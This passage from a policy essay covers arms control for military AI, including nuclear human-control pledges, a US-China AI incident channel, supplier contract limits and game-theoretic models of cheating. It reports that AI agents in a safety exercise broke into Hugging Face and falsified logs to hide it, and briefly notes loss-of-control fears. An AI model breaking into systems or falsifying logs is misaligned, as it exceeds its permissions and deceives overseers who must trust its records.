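Non-binding declarations are the easiest to agree on and can cover far more than autonomous weapons. The best known come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

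At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. The signers included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China attended but did not sign.

Governments that reject treaties often say they prefer voluntary principles, and the United States was asking for non-binding guidelines on autonomous weapons in the same year. Its refusal to sign in A Coruña makes that request less convincing, though it may have objected to particular wording and not to principles as such. The summits have also moved in the opposite direction from the General Assembly's votes, with the largest military powers dropping out as the summit texts became more specific.

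SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that governments might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with these wider discussions of military AI. In October 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute announced another voluntary effort, a forum that would write guidelines for companies to follow when they design and develop military AI, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The expert group had removed those two stages from its own text a month earlier. Companies would be free to ignore the guidelines, but neither Russia nor the United States could veto them.

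## Rules on use and human control

New START did not forbid either country to use nuclear weapons, but it affected their use indirectly, because the weapons a country has ready determine what it could gain by attacking first in a crisis. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one missile in its silo. Destroying 400 missiles would then take 800 warheads, more than half of the 1,550 that the treaty allowed. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two warheads for every one it destroys. If each carries three, it destroys 1,200 warheads with 800, which makes striking first much more attractive. New START permitted both arrangements, but its limit on warheads made an attack on single-warhead missiles very unattractive.

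Most military AI is hard to count, so numerical limits are mostly impractical. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead. Governments have done this for a century, through promises not to use certain weapons and agreements that make accidents less dangerous.

### Promises not to use a weapon

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war but provided for no inspectors or penalties. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which reduced the ban to a promise not to use gas first.

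Italy broke the Geneva Protocol's ban on using gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq broke it in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Yet Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks of gas during the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. The obvious difference is that Ethiopia and Iran could not readily retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation probably restrained the Second World War powers more than the protocol did, although the protocol gave both sides the same clear limit. Breaches were also easy to recognise afterwards. Gas leaves burns and chemical traces, and UN investigators confirmed its use against Iranian soldiers, but the wreckage of a drone strike does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

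The nuclear powers' negative security assurances to other states are weaker in form. The Conference on Disarmament has had them on its agenda for decades without producing a treaty. In 1995 the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises each issued an assurance, and all except China attached conditions. Those four excluded, for example, a non-nuclear state that attacks them in alliance with a nuclear one. In 2025 the General Assembly supported binding arrangements by 120 votes to none, with 60 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will.

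Ukraine's experience shows how far such a promise can be relied on. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine a nuclear assurance and promised to respect its borders. Russia broke the promise about borders in 2014 and again in 2022. It has made nuclear threats during the war but has not used a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 it widened its nuclear doctrine, so that an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support counts as a joint attack. A government can weaken a unilateral assurance by publishing a new document. India told a General Assembly committee in October 2026 that it was ready to turn its assurances, including its policy of no first use, into multilateral legal commitments, as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This would make the assurances harder to withdraw but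 would not make them easier to verify.

### Agreements for crises

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. The following year, the two governments set up a direct link, the hotline. It carried text instead of speech, so translators had time to work and both sides had the same written words. Leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and the two countries modernised it several times.

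The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with American and Soviet warships that shadowed each other, sometimes closely enough to collide. It requires crews to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their manoeuvres, and refrain from mock attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. The two navies agreed to meet every year to review complaints. The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983, but it could not stop a government that wanted a dangerous encounter. In April 2016 Russian jets flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic.

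Since 1988 the United States and Russia have also had to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. When Russia suspended New START in 2023 and stopped sending that treaty's notifications, it said it would continue to send the launch notifications required since 1988.

Russia kept its launch notifications because they reveal little and protect it from an American mistake. American satellites would see the launches anyway. Russia dropped the New START notifications because the United States learned from them where Russian missiles were and when they moved. The naval rules were also easy to follow, and a captain could see whether the other ship obeyed them. The launch notifications and naval rules therefore avoided most of the trade-off between transparency and security that makes inspections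 so hard to negotiate.

A message can still fail to reach the person who needs it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active before it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

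### Human control of nuclear launch

Biden and Xi made the best-known promise about AI and nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. The agreed wording, quoted in the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is much narrower than Chatham House's paraphrase, which described a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The resolution also quotes a French and British policy that is broader than the Lima wording, and its own demand is broader still.

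| Who | What must remain under human control |
|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| France and Britain | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems as a whole, including any AI in them |

Suppose a program combines radar and satellite data and reports with 95 per cent certainty that an attack is under way. The president has six minutes to decide and orders retaliation. This would satisfy the 2024 wording, because a person made the decision, but it would satisfy the French and British wording only if people also had a real part in judging whether the warning was true.

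In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing and a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He could overrule the computer because he had other information and a reason to doubt the warning. An officer who receives a single assessment that an AI system has combined from several sources may have no other information and no reason to doubt it.

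The Assembly's resolution reflects a similar concern, listing shortened response times and automation bias among the dangers. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. They may tell other governments how they carry out these policies, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, also argued at a forum in November 2026 that fast systems could leave people less opportunity to deliberate and calm a crisis.

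Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that the nuclear-weapon states all opposed it or abstained. China therefore abstained on a broader version of what it had affirmed with Biden, and France and Britain opposed a text that cites their own policy. The American delegation objected in general to UN rules on AI. It said the Assembly's other resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime", in a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

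Governments continued to discuss the subject in 2026. The resolution put it on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, and in June governments held three days of informal talks in Geneva on military AI more generally, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the first such gathering under UN auspices. India told the Assembly's committee in October that humans should take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reports that Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said in November that his country was still leading an initiative to keep AI from making decisions about weapons of mass destruction. On 4 December the 75 members of the nuclear ban treaty called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference, according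 to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, China, France, Britain and India) have publicly accepted that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They disagree with most other states about how many of the systems that support that decision the commitment should cover, and whether the United Nations should have any say in the matter.

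### The US-China incident channel

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always be under human control. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify a message or what the message should contain.

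The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the next meeting to advance the dialogue. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that nine days later, at the Shenzhen summit, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism that would include Russia. Xi's statements in September and Bessent's in November concern AI in general, so they do not renew the specific 2024 promise about nuclear weapons.

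In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several specialists described how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason for a message would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without being told to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command.

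A government knows when to send notice of a missile launch because it carries out the launch itself. It may not know about an AI incident until a company reports it, and the company may not know either. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government could have truthfully denied any knowledge of the attack for that week. Triolo therefore argues that the United States and China first need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other.

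He also thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, provided that it protects sensitive information. A useful report of a break-in might reveal what a model can do and which defences failed. Military channels between the two countries have failed before when relations were tense. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled to get their Chinese counterparts to answer the telephone. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and its defence minister declined an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Some channels reopened after Biden and Xi met that November. The Soviet hotline survived bad relations, but China has withheld contact when displeased. An AI channel would be more reliable if technicians tested it every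 day, because closing it would then take a deliberate decision.

### Rules that armies and suppliers set for themselves

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people read it that way. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before soldiers receive them. The officials check, among other things, whether testing has shown that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and whether operators can understand it.

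Some weapons need no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and certain supervised systems that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is public, so rivals know the rule, but they cannot attend a review or see its results. The Pentagon can change the rule without asking another government.

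Suppliers can also set rules on use. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to allow any lawful military use of them. The company insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, which could also cost it business with defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

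OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Under the wording it published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change to them would not loosen the restriction. But the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons after a review. OpenAI's other safeguard, supplying the models only through its cloud, may restrict their use more, because a drone that loses its connection also loses access to the model.

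Unlike a foreign inspector, a supplier that runs the model on its own computers may be able to see how the customer uses it, and can refuse service. It loses most of this control once the customer has a copy on its own machines. The Pentagon's response to Anthropic also shows how much pressure a large customer can apply. An army that dislikes one company's terms can go to another company or use a model that anyone can download. Contract terms restrain one army at most, and they become arms control only if rival governments know about them and restrain themselves in return.

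### An approval every 20 seconds

An army that has promised human control might give an officer 20 seconds to approve or reject each target its system recommends. The weapon cannot fire without her approval, but it is unclear whether this arrangement keeps the promise.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported a similar case, in which officers using a system called Lavender often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. Its sources put the system's error rate at about ten per cent. The Israeli military denied that a machine chose its targets and said analysts had to examine each one independently.

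If the officer reviews one recommendation every 20 seconds, she handles 180 an hour, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. If a tenth of them are wrong and she catches a quarter of the mistakes, she will approve 108 wrong targets. If she had five minutes for each, she would handle 96 in a shift, of which about ten would be wrong. If the extra time let her catch three quarters of those, she would approve two or three wrong targets. The share of wrong targets among those she approves would fall from about 8 per cent to 3. The army would also attack only about a fifteenth as many targets, so a commander under pressure might prefer the shorter time.

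If the promise means only that a person approves each attack, the army has kept it. The arrangement might also count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, which would exempt it from senior review. If the promise means that a person makes the decision, whether the army has kept it depends on what the officer knows before the 20 seconds begin. An officer who has watched a rocket launcher for an hour may need only a moment to confirm that no civilians have approached, but one who sees only a name, a score and a point on a map has no basis for disagreeing. The draft rules on autonomous weapons refer to "context-appropriate" control, which allows either reading. WAM reports that a UN research institute is trying to reduce such confusion with a shared lexicon of terms like autonomy.

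An officer's own army could test whether she checks an AI system's targeting recommendations before approving them. In an exercise, it could insert false targets among the recommendations, with evidence of the error that a careful officer would notice. If she approves 48 of 50 false targets and 98 per cent of the real ones, her review does almost nothing to separate the two. The army could also compare how often officers reject recommendations and check whether they open the supporting images before deciding.

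Outsiders could tell much less, because an enemy can see the explosions but can't tell how many officers approved the attack. Sealed engagement records would help only if the attacking government kept them honestly and agreed to open them. Soldiers involved may talk to reporters, as in the Israeli case, but the government may dispute their account.

A more specific promise would help. An army could promise that officers will see at least two independent sources of evidence before approving a target, approve no more than a set number of targets an hour, and face no penalty for refusing one. Rivals still could not observe whether officers followed these rules, but investigators who obtained the records would know what counted as a breach.

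### What an unverifiable promise is worth

Critics object that nobody can verify promises to keep weapons under human control. A government could endorse human control of nuclear launch but secretly let a program issue the order. Worse, a rival that believed the promise might take fewer precautions.

Supporters reply that states give up little by making such promises, and that the promises make crises easier to manage. For nuclear launch, the first claim is largely right, because few leaders want a program to start a nuclear war on their behalf. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has some reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had cut off the leadership, though by most accounts it still left the last step to officers in a bunker. The promise is therefore most likely to fail in a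 state that thinks its command could not survive an attack, and a rival that wants human control there should avoid threatening that command.

A government's notice that an AI attack was an accident can be useful even if governments sometimes lie. Suppose an AI agent shuts down hospitals in one country, and that country's leaders think it equally likely that a rival government ordered the attack or that it was an accident. They expect the rival to send a prompt notice after 80 per cent of accidents and a false one after 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. A notice then raises the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. If the rival were equally likely to send a notice in either case, the notice would not change the leaders' estimate. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as technical details that help the victim stop the agent, makes lying harder and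 the notice more useful.

In the same example, the rival's silence lowers the probability that the incident was an accident to 20 per cent. A channel could therefore make a crisis worse if the rival had an accident and did not yet know about it. In July, OpenAI did not know about its own accident for a week. Governments would need to allow for such a delay before treating silence as a sign of guilt.

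Human control is a greater disadvantage on the battlefield. Besides the problem of jamming, many targets will escape if an officer takes five minutes to approve each one. A losing army has a strong reason to shorten that time or drop the approval, and its enemy probably could not prove that it had.

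## Who has to be bound, and why they would agree

Nothing replaced New START when it expired. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to keep the central limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. In early February negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed keeping the limits for six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. By August the two governments were no longer talking about the subject, according to Kommersant.

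Both sides knew how to count these weapons and had inspected them for years. The limits lapsed because the United States no longer wanted them on the same terms.

### What the United States objected to

DiNanno gave the American case to the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026. He pointed out that the treaty's text allowed no second extension, but Putin's offer did not need one. His main objection was that a treaty with Russia alone had become "simply inappropriate", because China was building up quickly and New START covered none of its weapons. FDD's *Expiration of New START Offers Chance for U.S. To Revamp Nuclear Posture* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, cites Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads to more than 600 by 2024 and will pass 1,000 by 2030.

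Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, described the problem as a grid in a talk transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). Its three columns are the United States, Russia and China, and its two rows are long-range and short-range warheads. New START limited two of the six boxes, US and Russian long-range warheads.

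DiNanno traced the gap in short-range weapons to 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of them and Gorbachev promised to do the same. Neither promise was legally binding, and DiNanno said Russia had ignored its own. He overstated this. Russia has far fewer short-range warheads today than the Soviet Union had in 1991, but it kept and modernised many more than the United States did.

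These are good reasons to want a broader treaty, but weaker reasons to refuse to keep the old limits for a year while negotiating one. Keeping them would have done nothing about China, but without them the United States may face a larger Russian force as well. Two days before the treaty expired, Gottemoeller warned a Senate committee that dealing with China's build-up and a rapid Russian upload of warheads at the same time would harm American security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). A better objection was that Putin had offered neither inspections nor data, so the United States would have had to check Russia's restraint by satellite. But U.S. officials thought they could detect a large breach that way.

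FDD wants the United States to adjust its nuclear forces first and agree to limits later. NATO did something similar when it began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to ban the whole class. But that success also depended on Gorbachev, and a build-up could just as well persuade Russia and China to build more.

American officials have not agreed on which countries should take part in arms control talks. Trump told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese", while Yeaw spoke in February of multilateral talks. The Arms Control Association complains that DiNanno did not explain what format the talks would take or what each side might gain from them.

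### Why China refuses

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, answered DiNanno the same day. He said China would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" because Russia and the United States had to cut their arsenals first. He also urged Washington to respond positively to Putin's offer, which would have required nothing of China.

China has more than 600 warheads, and Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang. If all three froze their arsenals, China would be stuck at a disadvantage of about eight to one. If all three accepted New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its arsenal before the limit affected it. If Russia and the United States came down to China's level, they would give up almost nine tenths of their warheads. At present, each of these limits would be unacceptable or useless to at least one of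 the three.

Yeaw asked his audience whether China would have any incentive for serious arms control once it had reached parity, and clearly thought it would not. History suggests otherwise, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles. A 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed by Hatz, similarly argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The Soviet Union had earlier rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China may therefore become more willing to negotiate in the 2030s, though with limits set much higher than the United States would like.

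Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first leader-level discussion of nuclear arms control since New START expired. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. Three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration contains no limits or timetable and does not mention AI.

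After his summit with Trump and Xi, Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their "peace declaration", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) reports that he also praised the talks for helping the three leaders understand one another. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the meeting could at best begin a process leading to negotiations, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*.

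### Parity, parties and exit

New START suited two countries with similar long-range forces because the same limits could apply to both. Three countries cannot share a limit so easily. Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China together, since it may have to deter both at once, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States. If u, r and c are the limits for the United States, Russia and China, the American demand is u ≥ r + c and the Russian demand is r ≥ u. Together they require r ≥ r + c, which is possible only if China's limit is zero.

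The contradiction disappears if governments care about how many of their weapons would survive an attack rather than whether they match their rivals. The Pentagon reasoned this way in 2012 when it concluded that a larger Russian force would give Russia little advantage. But equal numbers are easier to justify to a parliament.

States have sometimes accepted unequal limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States kept. Japan would probably have lost a shipbuilding race, and in return for its accepting the ratio, the other two promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan came to resent the ratio, gave notice in December 1934 and left the treaty two years later.

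Adding a party also brings in that party's rivals. Russia wants Britain and France in any future talks. A limit on China would raise the question of India's arsenal, and a limit on India would raise the question of Pakistan's.

A government is more willing to sign a treaty if it knows it can leave. New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The notice period gave the other side time to prepare, and neither side could load all its stored warheads in three months. Withdrawal is more dangerous if a member can prepare for it while still in the treaty. North Korea already had a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

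### When cheating pays

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, describes the incentive to keep an agreement. Two states have agreed to restrain themselves. In each period a state gets R if both comply, T if it cheats while the other complies, and P if both arm. T is greater than R, so cheating is tempting, and R is greater than P, so both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. If one state cheats, the other takes k periods to find out, and from then on both arm. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, δ is the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one.

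Averaged over time with these weights, restraint is worth R. Cheating is worth (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P, because the cheater gets T until the other side finds out and P afterwards. Restraint is at least as good if

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 2/4 = 0.5. If the other side detects cheating after one period, a government needs a δ of at least 0.5 to comply. If detection takes four periods, δ must be at least 0.5^(1/4), or about 0.84. So when detection is slow, an agreement works only between governments that care a good deal about the future. A leader who expects a war next year has a low δ and will cheat more readily.

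The model assumes that the cheater loses its advantage once the other side arms. Suppose instead that, with probability q, the cheater has by then gained a permanent lead and so keeps getting 5 in every later period. Its expected payoff in each period after discovery rises from 1 to 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. The table shows the lowest δ at which restraint still holds.

| Periods before detection | No chance of a decisive lead | 25% chance | 50% chance |
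|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Never holds |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | Never holds |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | Never holds |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.95 | Never holds |

At a 50 per cent chance of a decisive lead, the cheater can expect 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 after discovery, the same as from restraint, and it has already received a higher payoff before discovery. It therefore won't comply at any δ below one. Faster detection helps only if inspectors catch the cheating early enough to reduce the chance of a decisive lead.

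The payoffs are invented and no government calculates like this, but the model helps explain why New START could work despite imperfect inspections. A few hundred extra warheads would not have let Russia disarm the United States, so q was close to zero.

### What follows detection

The model also assumes that the injured state responds as soon as it finds out. The American strategist Fred Iklé questioned this in his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection—What?* He argued that a government thinking of cheating worries less about discovery than about its consequences, which may be slight. The injured government may doubt its evidence, dislike the cost of rearming, or be unwilling to admit that its policy has failed. In March 1935 Germany announced that it was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that allowed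 it a larger fleet than the treaty had.

DiNanno quoted Iklé in his speech and cited the American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of a proper response. The United States was slow to respond. It publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty, left in 2019, and first sent a ground launcher that the treaty would have banned to the Philippines in 2024.

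In the formula, k should therefore count the periods until the response takes effect. A government with δ = 0.9 and the payoffs above will comply if the response takes effect within six periods, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53, but not if it takes seven, since 0.9^7 is about 0.48. It would therefore cheat if detection took two periods and the response took five more.

Governments may also disagree about whether anyone cheated. In February 2026, US officials DiNanno and Yeaw said that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a monitoring station in Kazakhstan and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban's monitoring organisation, said its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that this data alone could not show what caused them. Others could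 not confirm the accusation, and inspectors could visit the site only if the test ban were in force, which it is not.

### The same bargain for AI

The United States is ahead of China in AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but he was defending American export controls at the time and had a reason to describe the lead as large. The size of the lead matters because a freeze on chips would preserve it, much as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would preserve the American lead in atomic energy, but an equal cap would require the United States to give up its lead. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

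Unequal stocks of chips also make it harder to agree on terms for exit. Suppose one country has ten million chips and another has two million, and both switch most of them off under an agreement. If the agreement collapses, the first country can resume training with five times as much computing power as the second. The second might therefore insist that the first destroy chips or move them abroad, which the first would probably refuse to do.

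Parity would make an agreement easier to accept, but without an agreement it could make a race more dangerous. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. In the same model, safety work can also increase the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

Rapid progress affects the bargain through both k and q. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of progress that triples the efficiency of AI methods each year. If one country secretly kept up that rate while the other stood still, it could get nine times as much from the same chips after two years. Nobody knows whether this would give it a decisive military lead. Its army would have to turn a better AI model into working weapons and train people to use them, and nuclear submarines would still be at sea. But governments act on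 what they fear, and a government that puts the chance of a decisive lead at 50 per cent has no reason in the model to comply.

New START limited missiles that the American and Russian governments owned, but a government that signed an AI agreement would have to control private companies, which compete with one another and may know more than the government's inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with private companies by requiring each member to pass laws that bind everyone on its territory. An AI agreement could do the same, but its members would also need to decide how to treat a breach that a company had hidden from its own government, because a single dishonest company could end the agreement if members responded to every breach with an arms race.

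Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, increase the number of parties that matter. Few countries could train the largest models, so an agreement on large training runs might start with two governments. Once a company publishes a model, no government can recall it, and any army with suitable computers can fine-tune a copy. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could stop future releases, but it would have no effect on models that others already have.

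### Four proposals

Most proposals for how the great powers should deal with each other on AI concern advanced general-purpose models, which would affect armed forces but are not themselves weapons. The proposals differ mainly on whether restraint can be made worthwhile, and how.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | How it would change the incentives |
|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement (Kissinger and Allison) | The United States and China first | A shared view of the dangers |
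| Verified halt (MIRI) | A coalition led by the same two | Quick detection, and little to gain by cheating |
| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks and others) | Nobody, at least formally | A cheater loses its project before it wins |
| Racing ahead (Aschenbrenner) | The United States and its allies | A lead too large to challenge |

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that the United States and China were the only two AI superpowers and so had a brief chance to set rules between themselves. They wanted the two presidents to discuss the risks privately, with advice from a joint group of scientists, and expected a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to follow later. Neither side would have to do much at first, which makes their plan the easiest to begin. But it doesn't specify a limit, so it leaves open what either country would gain from restraint. The two governments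 have since followed much of the advice about talking but haven't agreed on a limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the danger of losing control of AI, published a draft agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about one five-hundredth the size of the run in the verification example. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The chip threshold is low because the training limit is low. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, 300 could reach the limit in about 100 days, whereas 16 would need about five years.

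MIRI's case rests on the belief that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would probably destroy whoever built it as well as their rivals. A government that shared this belief would put T below the payoff for restraint, rather than at 5. It would have no temptation to cheat, and would mainly need assurance that others understood the danger too. But a government that thinks it could control such a system would put T far above 5 and expect a decisive lead. Agreement would therefore depend on shared beliefs about the technology, which inspections cannot supply. The draft concedes that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

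Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the sabotage scheme, in 2025. The threat of sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, should deter any state from seeking dominance in AI. In the model, this threat reduces q, the chance that cheating produces a decisive lead. If q were 60 per cent, restraint would never hold. If sabotage stopped half of those attempts, q would fall to 30 per cent, and restraint would hold at a δ of about 0.71 when detection takes one period.

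The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading about timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after it has been attacked, so it doesn't have to guess what its rival is about to do. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its model, and the attacker must judge from outside how close that is. If it guesses wrong, it has needlessly attacked another nuclear power's industry. If it waits too long, the rival may already have copied the finished model elsewhere. This would give each side a reason to hurry, as did the fear of surprise attack that arms control was meant to reduce. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise some of this danger and suggest that states build data centres away from cities and make clear which projects they would attack.

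In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing ahead. He argued that a close race would leave no time for safety, while an American lead of a year or two would let developers slow down at the most dangerous moment. Once its lead was secure, in his view, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules. His plan accounts for the problem of a decisive lead, and it doesn't depend on trusting a rival or inspecting its data centres.

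History gives the plan less support. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and offered a form of international control, but could not get the Soviet Union to accept it. Secrecy did not protect the American lead for long either. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and inferred that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if security were as strict as at Los Alamos. Racing also makes sabotage more likely, since China would have strong reason to prevent a lead that the United States intended to make permanent.

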